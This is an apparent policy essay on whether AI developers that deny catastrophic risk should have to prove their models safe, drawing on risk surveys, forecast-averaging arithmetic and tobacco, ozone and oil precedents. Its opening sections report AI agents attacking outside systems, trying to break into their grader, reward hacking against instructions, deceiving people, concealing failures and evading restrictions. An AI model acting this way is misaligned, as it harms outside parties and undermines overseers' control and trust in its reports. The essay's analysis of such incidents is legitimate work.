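Attackers have reportedly used DeepSeek and Kimi models. Axios reports that researchers at a firm called Dream found in August that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An open-source agent can run on a closed model, however, so that attack may not have involved an open one. And a report that an attacker used a particular model doesn't establish that he needed it, since he might have succeeded with an older model or with none. The controlled tests are better evidence of what the models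 add.

Loss of control is different because it also depends on a model's tendencies, as DeepSeek acknowledges in its policy, and a firm's training methods shape those tendencies. The recent American warnings followed incidents in which agents at OpenAI and, less severely, at Anthropic attacked outside systems. A rival's agents could be just as capable but, because they were trained differently, stay within the limits set for them.

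The evidence on whether dissenting firms' models show the same dangers is mixed. In September, Reuters identified at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, concealed failures or tried to get round restrictions. But it found no evidence that any of them had escaped its operators' control, according to The Straits Times. This is only mildly reassuring, because Chinese developers publish few safety results and a model that trails the leading ones by several months may not yet be capable enough to escape.

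Dissenting firms' models do seem to show some of the same tendencies. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so to reach the right answer. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system ignores the rules to get a rewarded result. OpenAI's agents did something similar on a far larger scale when they tried to break into the system grading them. In A Security's test, DeepSeek's model reported findings outside its assigned task at least 4.5% of the time, compared with under 2.5% for the others. Neither GLM-5.3's lapse nor DeepSeek's is dangerous by itself. But developers everywhere reward models for correct answers in much the same way, so that shared training method could well be the cause.

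The most awkward incident for a dissenting firm became public in August 2026, when it emerged that one of Meta's models had hacked another company during a test. Its significance depends on the cause. If the testers gave the model the wrong target, the incident shows that Meta needs better testers. If the model could tell that it had left the test and carried on, then Meta, which trained its models separately from OpenAI and Anthropic, has produced the same fault they did. That would make it harder to blame the fault on any one company's carelessness.

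An advocate can therefore already make a fairly good case for requiring Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek to test for hacking ability before they publish weights. Making the same case about loss of control requires tests of how models behave when rules block them from reaching a goal. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 covered the model's abilities, safeguards and resistance to hijacking by outsiders. A model could do well on all of these and still break its operator's rules without anyone asking it to.

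## How much a split among developers should change the estimate

Tests can show that a model can break into a network, but not how likely such abilities are to cause a catastrophe. To estimate that, a regulator has to rely partly on judgement, and the people with relevant experience disagree. One approach is to treat the developers as witnesses who give conflicting accounts of the same danger, and ask what a reasonable listener should believe after hearing them all. Chief executives have money at stake whichever side they take, so it is worth hearing first from people who do not run the companies.

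### Researchers, forecasters and staff

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, its latest round, was published in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake.

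Respondents to one question estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents said at least 10%.

Nine out of ten people invited to take the survey did not reply, and people who weren't worried may have been the most likely to ignore the invitation. A commenter on an AI Impacts post raised this objection about the previous round, which had a 15% response rate. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that the invitation did not mention risk and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little about the subject also had the same median answer as everyone else.

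In the new round, 1,489 people answered one of the three versions, with a mean of 18.2%. If everyone else on the mailing list would have said zero, the mean would still be about 1.4%, but the median would be zero. So even if self-selection were this extreme, some researchers would still be worried, though they would be unusual. Portfolio adds that the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less at these venues.

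Self-selection can be far worse than this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of around 50% to a similar question, asked of people at a Harvard event on the subject before it started.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts about the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. People who join such a panel probably find AI forecasting more worthwhile than their colleagues do, but it is hard to say whether that makes them more worried.

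The third source is *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that employees of AI companies published on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, all from companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories on the day it was published and counted 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta in *Pacing the Frontier*.

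The letter's signatories are entirely self-selected, because a petition records only the people who agree with it. Sixty-two signatures from Meta would be impressive if 100 of its researchers had considered the letter, but not if 5,000 had. The letter also gives no probability, but it does show disagreement within Meta. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, signed it less than two weeks before Zuckerberg published an essay expressing surprise at talk of "doom". There is also disagreement among people connected to the conceding firms. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, dismisses the doomsday arguments as "sci-fi" in CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026).

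### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the conceding firms put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and the dissenting firms put it at 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. Amodei's range in 2023 started at 10%, but neither Zuckerberg nor Huang appears to have published a number. Suppose also that the listener has no reason to trust either camp more, and gives them equal weight.

The simplest method is to add the two figures and halve the result:

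(10% + 0.01%) ÷ 2 ≈ 5%.

This suits a listener who thinks one camp is right but cannot tell which. The dissenters' figure hardly affects the answer, which would still be 5% if they had said zero.

The other common method averages the odds geometrically. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so 10% becomes 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 1/9, and 0.01% becomes 1/9,999. The listener multiplies the two odds and takes the square root:

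√(1/9 × 1/9,999) ≈ 1/300.

Odds of 1 to 300 mean one chance in 301, or about 0.33%. With this method, a tenfold change in either camp's odds changes the combined odds by the same factor whatever the starting point, so the dissenters can lower the estimate as strongly as the warners can raise it. If a new test result doubles each camp's odds, the combined odds also double, which is not true of the plain average.

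Wasil and colleagues give 1 in 100,000 as an example of the limit a regulator might set for the gravest risks: AI-enabled biological weapons, cyberattacks that threaten national security, and widespread loss of control. The plain average is about 5,000 times that limit, and the geometric average is about 330 times.

To bring the second answer down to the limit, the dissenters would have to put the odds at about one in a billion. The combined odds would have to be about 1/100,000. They are the square root of the product of the two groups' odds, so that product would have to be (1/100,000)², or 1 in 10 billion. Since the warners' odds are 1/9, the dissenters' odds would have to be 9 in 10 billion.

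| Dissenting firms say (conceding firms say 10%) | Plain average | Geometric average of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 0.33% |
| 1 in a million | 5% | 0.033% |
| 1 in a billion | 5% | 0.001%, roughly the limit |

Part of this result follows from the figures chosen for the example. Any average of two figures lies between them, and the dissenters' original 1 in 10,000 is already ten times the limit. A firm that gave that figure for its own activities would fail Wasil and colleagues' test even if no other firm had given an estimate. The row for 1 in a million is more informative. A firm could believe that its work was ten times safer than the limit requires, and the listener's estimate would still be 33 times the limit.

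### Whether the figures describe the same event

Averaging the warnings from inside the AI companies would be meaningless because the estimates don't share a time period or the same assumptions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave more than 10% for extinction within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50%, with no period in the cited statement. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, but only if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

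Differences in the time period and the assumed pace of progress can make people who agree appear to disagree widely. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 0.08% for a catastrophe by 2030 with slow progress, and 10%, or 125 times as much, for one by 2100 with rapid progress. A conceding firm thinking about the century and a dissenting firm thinking about its next product could therefore disagree much less than their estimates imply.

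Some low forecasts also assume that governments will act. Several panel members doubted that a catastrophe would kill 10% of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. A legislator can't use those forecasts as a reason to reject such rules.

The comparison with the limit is loose for a similar reason. Wasil and colleagues' limit applies to what one developer does, and their example gives no period, while the firms' imagined figures concern AI in general. Suppose the 0.33% covers ten years and the activities of 20 developers. Divided equally, that is about 1.7 in 100,000 per developer per year, which is still above the limit, but not by much. Dividing the plain average the same way gives 25 in 100,000, which is further above it. Before legislators compare any estimate with a limit, they need to decide whether the limit applies per developer, per model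 or per year.

### Whether the 10% has a basis

Geoffrey Hinton has said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He also said that nobody knows how to estimate it. If he is right about that, the 10% is closer to an expression of serious worry than a measurement.

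This matters most for the plain average, which a single developer can raise sharply by naming a large number. Suppose one toaster manufacturer announced a 10% chance that toasters would end civilisation. Averaging that equally with a rival's estimate of zero would give 5%, and every toaster would need a safety case. The sensible response is to ask the manufacturer for its reasons and give its number almost no weight if it has none. AI companies can offer reasons, including test results and recent incidents, but these support the claim that AI could cause serious harm better than they support any particular probability of extinction.

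Even a small chance that the warners are right can put the risk far above the limit, though. Suppose there is a 1% chance that their 10% estimate is right, and that otherwise the risk is zero. The overall risk is then 0.1%, which is 100 times the limit of 1 in 100,000. To bring it down to the limit, the listener would have to be 99.99% sure that the warners were wrong. A dissenting firm can fairly demand that the warners justify their estimate, but it would need very good evidence of its own to be that sure.

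How researchers ask the question may also affect the numbers. AI Impacts discusses an experiment in which a group gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when researchers first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". If that effect is common, it could produce the entire thousandfold gap between the two camps in the example. But AI Impacts says that it knows of only one such finding, and that people who have thought a lot about AI's effects do not give lower figures than others.

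It also defends rough estimates by pointing out, correctly, that every policy is a bet on the future. But AI Impacts itself thinks such estimates are often a better reason to investigate urgently than to act on the exact numbers. An estimate this rough therefore supports a duty to test models and report the results better than it supports a ban on any developer that cannot prove its risk is below 1 in 100,000.

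### When witnesses repeat one another

Ten people's accounts of a car crash are better evidence than one person's, unless nine of them only heard about it from the tenth. Philosophers who write about disagreement similarly argue that another person's agreement adds little if that person was bound to agree. Agreement is most informative when people reached the same view separately, from different evidence.

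*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) offers an extreme case. The researchers asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The typical answer was 10%, but the researchers thought the models were probably echoing their training data, including earlier polls of experts. The answers therefore shouldn't count as 241 more independent estimates.

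Statisticians who combine forecasts have a simple way to describe the problem. Suppose *n* forecasters are equally accurate, and ρ is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, with 0 meaning that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. The average of their forecasts is then as accurate as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With 1,000 forecasters and a correlation of only 0.1, the formula gives about ten. Adding another million would not raise it above ten, because the errors they share do not cancel out. With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 forecasters are worth two.

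Nobody knows how correlated warnings about AI are, but the correlation is surely not zero. Jacob Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic before he resigned in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% that same week, when he echoed Coxon's concerns. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the staff letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter and Altman's own calls for pacing are therefore not wholly separate evidence. But Hubinger's job is to study whether Anthropic's systems have the aims their makers intended, so he may well have reached his view before Coxon's warning.

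Firms that doubt the risk can repeat one another, just as firms that warn of it can. If several firms are relaxed because they all believe LeCun's argument that large language models will not reach human-level intelligence, their confidence rests on a single argument. It is therefore unfair to discount only the warnings for repetition.

The illustrative calculation already allows for some dependence, since it gives the two camps equal weight however many firms are in each. A listener who thought the warning firms were mostly repeating a single guess could cut their weight from a half to a tenth. The plain average would then fall to about 1% and the geometric average to about 0.02%, but even the geometric one would be 20 times the limit. When forecasters have separate evidence, the correction can raise the estimate instead. If two doctors who ran different tests each think a patient probably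 has a disease, the patient should consider the disease more likely than either doctor does alone.

### Why counting firms does not work

Suppose there are three conceding firms and three dissenting ones, all given equal weight. The geometric method gives 0.33%, as before. If three more dissenting firms are founded and also estimate 0.01%, the combined estimate drops to about 0.10%, although nobody has learned anything about AI. If the three conceding firms then merged into one, the combined estimate would drop further.

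A regulator who counted firms would also have to put most of the Chinese developers on one side, although they have given no probability of catastrophe. Weighting firms by revenue or computing power is no better, because a company can be large for reasons unrelated to its judgement.

A better method is to sort the testimony by the source of its information. If a dissenting firm had tested whether its model could carry out long network attacks and saw it fail, that new evidence should lower the estimate for that danger. A second firm citing the same tests should hardly change the estimate. Likewise, a new incident reported by a conceding firm should change it more than another executive's signature.

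### A risk on the other side of the scale

Even a well-founded estimate of 10% would show only that the danger was large, not that shifting the burden of proof would reduce it. If the rule also led to the concentrated control that Zuckerberg fears, a legislator would have to weigh that risk against the risk of catastrophe.

The choice of averaging method can decide the answer here, although it made no difference to whether the estimate exceeded the limit. Suppose that a burden-shifting rule would eliminate two-thirds of the risk of catastrophe. This would reduce a 5% risk by about 3.3 percentage points, but a 0.33% risk by only about 0.2. Suppose also that the rule would add one percentage point to the chance that a single company or government gains permanent, unchecked power, and that this outcome would be as bad as the catastrophe. The rule is then worth having on the first estimate but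 does more harm than good on the second.

Experts outside Meta also take concentrated power seriously. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, 23.5% put the centralisation of power among their top three concerns for 2025–2030. Only weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8%, ranked higher. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts thought centralisation was more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, even with cost-effective precautions. Their definition was broad, however, and included losses of more than $100 billion or civilisation-scale damage to democracy.

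Nobody asked these experts whether a burden of proof would concentrate power. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives some reason to think that fast progress could also do so. If AI advances rapidly, its median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. If progress is slow enough for institutions to adapt, the risks of catastrophe and concentrated power might both fall. A rule that slowed AI could then reduce the danger Zuckerberg describes, provided it did not also leave very few people in control of the technology.

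Researchers also disagree about how fast AI should be developed. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% were most optimistic about a faster pace over the next five years, 34% about a slower one, and 29% about the current one. Since about half of the respondents put the risk at 10% or more, many of them apparently do not think a large risk is enough to decide what to do about it.

Wasil and colleagues include concentration of power in their table of example risks, with a limit of 1 in 1,000. That is 100 times looser than their limit for loss of control, though they say the figures do not rank the dangers. Held to the same standard, legislators' own rule would fail if it added more than a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of an unprecedented concentration of power. Its advocates would then have to prove that it stays within that limit, for instance by showing that smaller developers could afford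 the required tests.

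## Past industries in which one firm conceded and others did not

In the tobacco, ozone-depleting chemical and oil industries, one company conceded a danger while others did not. Legislators later placed burdens on every company that made cigarettes or ozone-depleting chemicals, but the United States never placed a comparable burden on its oil companies. The fear that a burden of proof will entrench the strongest companies predates advanced AI. Competitors made that complaint about a 2009 tobacco law that the market leader supported.

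### Liggett's admission

On 20 March 1997 the Liggett Group, which made Chesterfield cigarettes, acknowledged that smoking causes cancer, that nicotine is addictive and that the industry aimed some of its marketing at minors. The New York Times (1997) reported that no American tobacco company had previously admitted a direct causal link between smoking and cancer. Liggett made these admissions to settle lawsuits by 22 states that wanted the industry to cover the cost of treating sick smokers.

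Liggett had less than 2% of the market, and Bennett LeBow, who chaired its parent company, had feared that losing to a single state in court would bankrupt it, according to PBS. The settlement let Liggett keep selling cigarettes in return for a quarter of its pretax profits for 25 years, plus up to $25 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Company Admits Smoking Leads to Cancer* put the previous year's profits at about $8 million. A quarter of that was about $2 million a year, while the states' health costs from smoking were an estimated $6 billion a year. The states cared more about Liggett's internal documents and witnesses than the money, because they planned to use them against the other companies.

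Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Lorillard, and Brown & Williamson had the other 98% of the market. They accused LeBow of legal "shenanigans" and persuaded a North Carolina judge to limit what Liggett could disclose. Philip Morris said the agreement "changes nothing". Industry officials also released a 1993 deposition in which LeBow had testified that he did not believe tobacco was addictive and did not know whether smoking caused lung cancer.

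The admission was poor testimony. LeBow had sworn the opposite four years earlier and had a strong financial reason to change his mind. The statement Liggett agreed to make also rested on other people's research. In the text, which appears in Law Insider's *Attorneys General Settlement Agreement* (1997), a director says he is not a scientist, acknowledges what "the Surgeon General and respected medical researchers have found", and notes that cigarettes had been linked to lung cancer as early as 1950. Another clause barred anyone from using the agreement in court as an admission by Liggett.

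The documents may have been more valuable, although several experts told The New York Times they expected the documents to have little effect, partly because many damaging papers were already public. In 1998 Philip Morris and three other companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years, according to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of Philip Morris's internal papers. Liggett's cooperation probably strengthened the states' position, but it is hard to say by how much.

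In 2006 a federal court treated Liggett, the firm that had conceded, more leniently than its rivals. Judge Gladys Kessler found that the tobacco companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking. She ordered the main companies to publish statements about the health effects of smoking and to stop using words such as "light" and "low tar". She exempted Liggett because it had left the conspiracy in 1997 and helped investigators, and because it held only 2.4% of the market, according to Oncology News International's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks*.

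Kessler's order was nearly the opposite of a burden that falls only on firms that concede a danger, but it depended on evidence about the conduct of Liggett's rivals. Philip Morris lost because the government showed that the company had deceived people, which Liggett's confession could not have shown by itself.

### The tobacco law that the market leader supported

In June 2009 Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. The Act requires the FDA to refuse to authorise a new tobacco product unless the company shows that selling it would be appropriate for protecting public health, as Perry, Wesneski and Chapla (2025) explain in *Supreme Court Unanimously Holds that FDA’s Denial of Applications to Market Flavored*. This shifts the burden of proof to the company, as the rule for new medicines does.

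However, the law has a large exemption. According to *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009), products that were on the market on 15 February 2007 do not need approval, and the FDA may not ban cigarettes or reduce their nicotine to zero. Marlboro cigarettes can therefore stay on sale without their maker proving anything, while a new product needs approval even if it may be less harmful.

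Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, supported the 2009 federal tobacco law. It had about 51% of the U.S. market at the time, while Reynolds American had less than 30% and Lorillard about 10%, according to CStore Decisions' *Big Tobacco May Benefit from FDA Ruling* (2009). Philip Morris's main competitors objected that restrictions on new products would lock in its market share, according to AOL News' *Congress passes historic tobacco bill*. A Reynolds spokesman called the measure "the most anti-competitive bill passed by Congress in decades" in Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*. An earlier version of the bill was already nicknamed the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", according to Oneindia (2007).

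The competitors' objection had some merit, because a company with half the market benefits from a law that keeps the market as it is, while a company with a tenth of it may need a new product to grow. Glantz and his co-authors, who wanted much stricter regulation, agreed that even a perfect law would help Philip Morris for this reason. They also thought the company wanted to repair its reputation and shift some of its legal responsibility for smokers' deaths to the government.

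But the exemption probably protected Philip Morris more than the burden of proof did. If every cigarette had needed approval, the company with the most cigarettes on sale would have had the most to lose. A law that exempted AI models released before a certain date would similarly protect whichever developer was ahead on that date. A law that applied the same test to old and new models would not, though the cost of the test could still favour large companies.

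By 2009 the tobacco companies' objections had also shifted, from whether smoking kills to what should be done about it. Lorillard complained that the FDA was already failing at its main job, according to CBS News, and Reynolds wanted more effort to go into teaching smokers how to reduce harm, according to The Washington Times (2009). Their dissent had moved from the kind LeCun expresses about AI to something closer to Zuckerberg's.

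### Enforcement against e-cigarettes

The burden has been heaviest for e-cigarette companies, to which the FDA generally applies the same rule. By January 2025 it had authorised 34 e-cigarette products, 30 tobacco-flavoured and four menthol, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation* (2025). None tasted of fruit, sweets or desserts. *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, a summary by the law firm Carlton Fields, describes a "mass boilerplate denial of millions of applications" for flavoured products.

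Some of the applicants challenged their refusals, and a federal appeals court set the FDA's orders aside as arbitrary. On 2 April 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* that the appeals court had been wrong to do so. But the FDA had failed to consider the applicants' marketing plans, and the justices sent the case back because the appeals court had used the wrong standard to decide whether that failure mattered, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025).

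E-cigarette companies are a useful comparison for dissenting AI developers. They had not confessed to anything, and they could argue that their products were safer than the cigarettes Congress had left on sale. They still had to prove their case to the FDA, which did not have to show that a particular fruit-flavoured liquid had hurt anyone. But Congress had decades of evidence about tobacco, and did not base this burden on Liggett's confession or Philip Morris's support. E-cigarettes also usually deliver nicotine, the same addictive drug as cigarettes, just as the two companies in the earlier example made the same pill.

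### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, plastic foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina published the theory that CFCs destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it blocks ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. DuPont was the world's largest producer of CFCs.

For more than a decade DuPont argued for waiting. In a 1986 position statement, it said that the theory predicted only gradual damage and that scientists seemed likely to settle the question fairly soon, so there was time to do the research first. Measurements had not shown a persistent change in total ozone. DuPont came to support an international limit on CFCs that year. But it still told Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation", according to *Du Pont*, a critical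 case study by the campaign group Greenpeace. A unilateral rule would have restricted DuPont's American factories but not its foreign competitors.

In September 1987, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to reduce CFC production. DuPont still did not plan to stop making the chemicals. In early March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, said that the evidence did not point to a need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions". Three weeks later the company announced that it would stop making CFCs, as the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reports.

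In between, a panel of scientists assembled by NASA had found that ozone had fallen since 1969 by as much as 3% over some densely populated parts of the United States and Europe, and by 5% or more over parts of the Southern Hemisphere. These losses were worse than scientists had expected. A 1987 expedition had also confirmed that chlorine was causing the Antarctic ozone hole, according to a Duke University timeline.

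DuPont's reversal is better evidence than Liggett's confession. DuPont had said that the data did not justify stopping production, and it changed its position when the data changed. Anyone who distrusted the company could read the same measurements. However, DuPont did not give a date for ending production, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*.

DuPont also stood to gain from the treaty. Maxwell and Briscoe, in *There's money in the air*, argue that the company's pursuit of its economic interests helped shape the treaty, along with the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of regulation in the United States. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and an international rule would create a market for more profitable substitutes. Greenpeace says that DuPont had suspended its research into alternatives in the early 1980s, when it expected no political pressure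 to use them. A company that develops a more expensive substitute may still need a law to sell it if customers prefer the cheaper chemical.

### How the Montreal Protocol reached countries that stayed out

American law could not have solved the problem alone. The world produced 2.28 billion pounds of CFCs in 1985, about 70% of it outside the United States, and CFCs do the same damage wherever they are released. Manufacturers could also have moved to any country that refused to join the treaty and exported to everyone else.

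To deal with this, Article 4 of the treaty required members to ban imports of CFCs from non-members within a year of its taking effect. Members later had to ban imports of listed products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and to consider restricting goods made with CFCs but not containing them. The treaty also restricted exports to non-members. A country that stayed out would therefore lose customers and, in time, suppliers.

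Article 4 contained an exception that resembles a burden of proof. Members could keep importing from a country outside the treaty if that country submitted data and the members determined that it was fully complying with the limits. The country did not have to sign anything or agree that CFCs were dangerous.

The Montreal Protocol offered financial help as an inducement, in addition to trade restrictions. In 1989 developing countries opposed a faster timetable because of the cost of substitutes and the remaining scientific uncertainty, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. The next year, members set up a fund to help them pay. Members also tightened the treaty repeatedly, since the 1987 version was only a partial solution, as Falkner (2005) argues. The treaty has since stopped 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting substances, according to *The global search and commercialization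 of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

### BP's break with the oil industry

John Browne, chief executive of the British oil company BP, gave a speech at Stanford University in May 1997, two months after Liggett's admission. He said that leading scientists had reached an effective consensus that people were influencing the climate. *Positive action by industry needed on global climate change, BP says* (Browne, 1997), a version published that June, argued that companies should not wait for conclusive proof. He said the time to consider policy was "when the possibility cannot be discounted" and society was taking it seriously.

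Browne's position is closer to the warnings about AI than anything Liggett or DuPont said, because he accepted a duty to act while the science was still incomplete. The rest of the industry had long held that scientists had not proved a link between car emissions and global warming. "He's out of the church," one industry figure said in the Los Angeles Times' *Oil Executive Breaks With Industry*.

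BP followed the speech with some action. It left the Global Climate Coalition, a lobbying group that opposed laws to cut emissions, and Shell left in 1998. BP also set itself a target for reducing its own emissions and met it eight years early, according to Environmental Defense's *BP Unveils Broad New Initiative To Cut Greenhouse Gases*. (Environmental Defense was a partner of BP's in a climate programme, so it was not a neutral judge.)

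E&E News' *Reflecting on BP’s ‘Beyond Petroleum’ shift, new study puts climate change responsibility* describes an essay concluding that the other major producers rejected Browne's call, and that BP eventually did too. A company that voluntarily concedes a danger can later change its mind, and its competitors don't have to concede it at all.

In July 1997 the U.S. Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution against any climate treaty that limited American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries, or that would seriously harm the economy. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which governments agreed on that December. Federal regulators later restricted emissions from cars and power plants at various times, but no law required an oil company to show that its products were acceptably safe for the climate before it sold them.

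### Why two industries faced a burden and one did not

The table compares the cases on the points that seem to have mattered most.

| | Tobacco | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceding firm | Liggett in 1997; Philip Morris later supported regulation | DuPont, which agreed to stop production in 1988 | BP in 1997 |
| Independent evidence | Medical research since at least 1950 | Measured ozone loss and a confirmed cause | Broad scientific agreement, which most of the industry disputed |
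| Substitutes | Not needed, since existing cigarettes stayed on sale | Promising ones by the late 1980s | Few that could replace oil cheaply |
| Gain to the conceding firm | Survival for Liggett; a protected lead for Philip Morris | A market for more profitable chemicals | Mostly reputation |
| Means of reaching foreign holdouts | Control over what companies sell in the United States | Trade limits, and money for poorer members | None that the Senate would accept |
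| Burden on all firms | Approval for new products from 2009 | Cuts in production, then a phase-out | No comparable burden in the United States |

All three industries had independent evidence, so that evidence cannot explain the difference by itself. The climate case differs more clearly in the other rows. Oil had no cheap replacement, BP could not expect to profit much from a strict law, and senators did not want to restrict American companies while foreign ones carried on.

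AI resembles the oil industry in that nobody has yet offered a system that does everything a leading model does without the danger, though older or narrower models may be adequate for many jobs. It is closer to the tobacco and ozone cases in that a leading developer could gain from a rule that its rivals find harder to meet. That possible gain alone is no reason to reject the rule, since DuPont's profits from substitutes did not make the ozone measurements false.

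Foreign developers are the hardest part of the comparison, because a customs officer can stop a refrigerator at a port, but people can copy an open-weight model over the internet. Governments have more control over chips and over companies that sell access to models, so trade limits modelled on Article 4 would probably have to start with those. The exception for complying outsiders also seems worth copying, since it would let a Chinese developer keep its access to foreign customers by submitting test results.

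### Whether the concessions caused the rules

The FDA issued restrictions on marketing tobacco to young people in August 1996, seven months before Liggett's admission, so the admission cannot have prompted them. The 2009 law put those restrictions into effect. The medical evidence was decades older than both the restrictions and the admission.

Philip Morris's support is a more plausible cause. Glantz and his co-authors report that supporters of the law believed they could win only by compromising with the industry. But in 2004 the House of Representatives rejected a bill that Philip Morris supported (UCSF, *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image*, 2005). The effort gained momentum only after Democrats took control of Congress, so the largest company's support was evidently not enough.

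Lawmakers did not always need a firm to concede before they acted. Congress banned smoking on short flights in 1988, on longer ones in 1989 and on all flights to and from the United States in 2000, despite what Glantz and his co-authors call "vehement opposition from the tobacco industry". The first ban came nine years before any cigarette company admitted that smoking causes cancer.

The order of events is similar for ozone. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol about six months before DuPont agreed to stop making CFCs. Later restrictions did follow DuPont's announcement, but DuPont and the governments were responding to the same measurements, so the timing does not show that the announcement led to the restrictions.

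DuPont's earlier support for an international limit may still have helped. If the largest producer had insisted that substitutes were impossible, governments might have settled for weaker cuts. In Maxwell and Briscoe's account, DuPont and other large producers played an important role in the negotiations.

In both the tobacco and CFC industries, there was probably enough independent evidence to justify a rule without the concession. The conceding firms helped in practical ways: Liggett supplied documents and witnesses, and DuPont made a phase-out look achievable. A conceding AI developer could likewise publish records of incidents or show that a safeguard works at a bearable cost.

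This section covers only three cases, all chosen because a company broke with the rest of its industry, so they cannot show how often legislators regulate an industry that stays united.

### Measured harms and forecast ones

The most important difference from AI is that researchers had measured the harms in these industries. Doctors could compare smokers with non-smokers, and instruments had recorded the loss of ozone. An AI catastrophe is a forecast, and the incidents that developers have reported, such as the attack on Hugging Face, are far smaller than the predicted disaster. An advocate who says that AI is "like tobacco" therefore implies a kind of evidence that does not exist yet.

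The ozone case contains a partial exception, in which the US government restricted an entire industry because of a predicted harm. It ended the use of CFCs in aerosols in 1978, only four years after Rowland and Molina published their theory. Eight years later, DuPont could still say that measurements showed no persistent change in total ozone.

This is probably the best precedent in this section for regulating AI before a catastrophe, but it is a modest one. The rule covered only one use of the chemicals, and spray cans could work with other propellants. Scientists could also test the chemistry behind the prediction in a laboratory, whereas no experiment can show how likely people are to lose control of AI. World production of CFCs dipped after the aerosol rule but was rising again by the early 1980s. Governments agreed to much larger cuts only after seeing the ozone hole over Antarctica.

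Waiting for measurements was also harmful. DuPont thought it could safely wait because any damage would be gradual, but CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. According to Duke University's timeline, the Antarctic ozone hole reached its largest size in 2000, 12 years after DuPont agreed to stop making the chemicals that caused it. Zuckerberg's proposal to adjust the strategy once harmful examples appear carries a similar risk.

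## What the law requires before it burdens firms that dispute the danger

A legislature can make a developer prove that its models are safe even if the developer has never admitted any danger, and American courts require little evidence to allow it. An agency usually needs more, because it has only the powers that a statute gives it. In an ordinary lawsuit, one company's warning does not count as another's admission.

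Suppose that Firm B, the invented developer that thinks no firm's models could cause a catastrophe, publishes its models' weights and trails the leading firms by about five months. A new rule applies to any model that can carry out a long attack on a company's network unaided. Before releasing such a model, its developer must show that the chance it will contribute to a catastrophe is acceptably low. B's next model has this ability, but B has no safety case, does not want to write one, and asks a court to strike the rule down.

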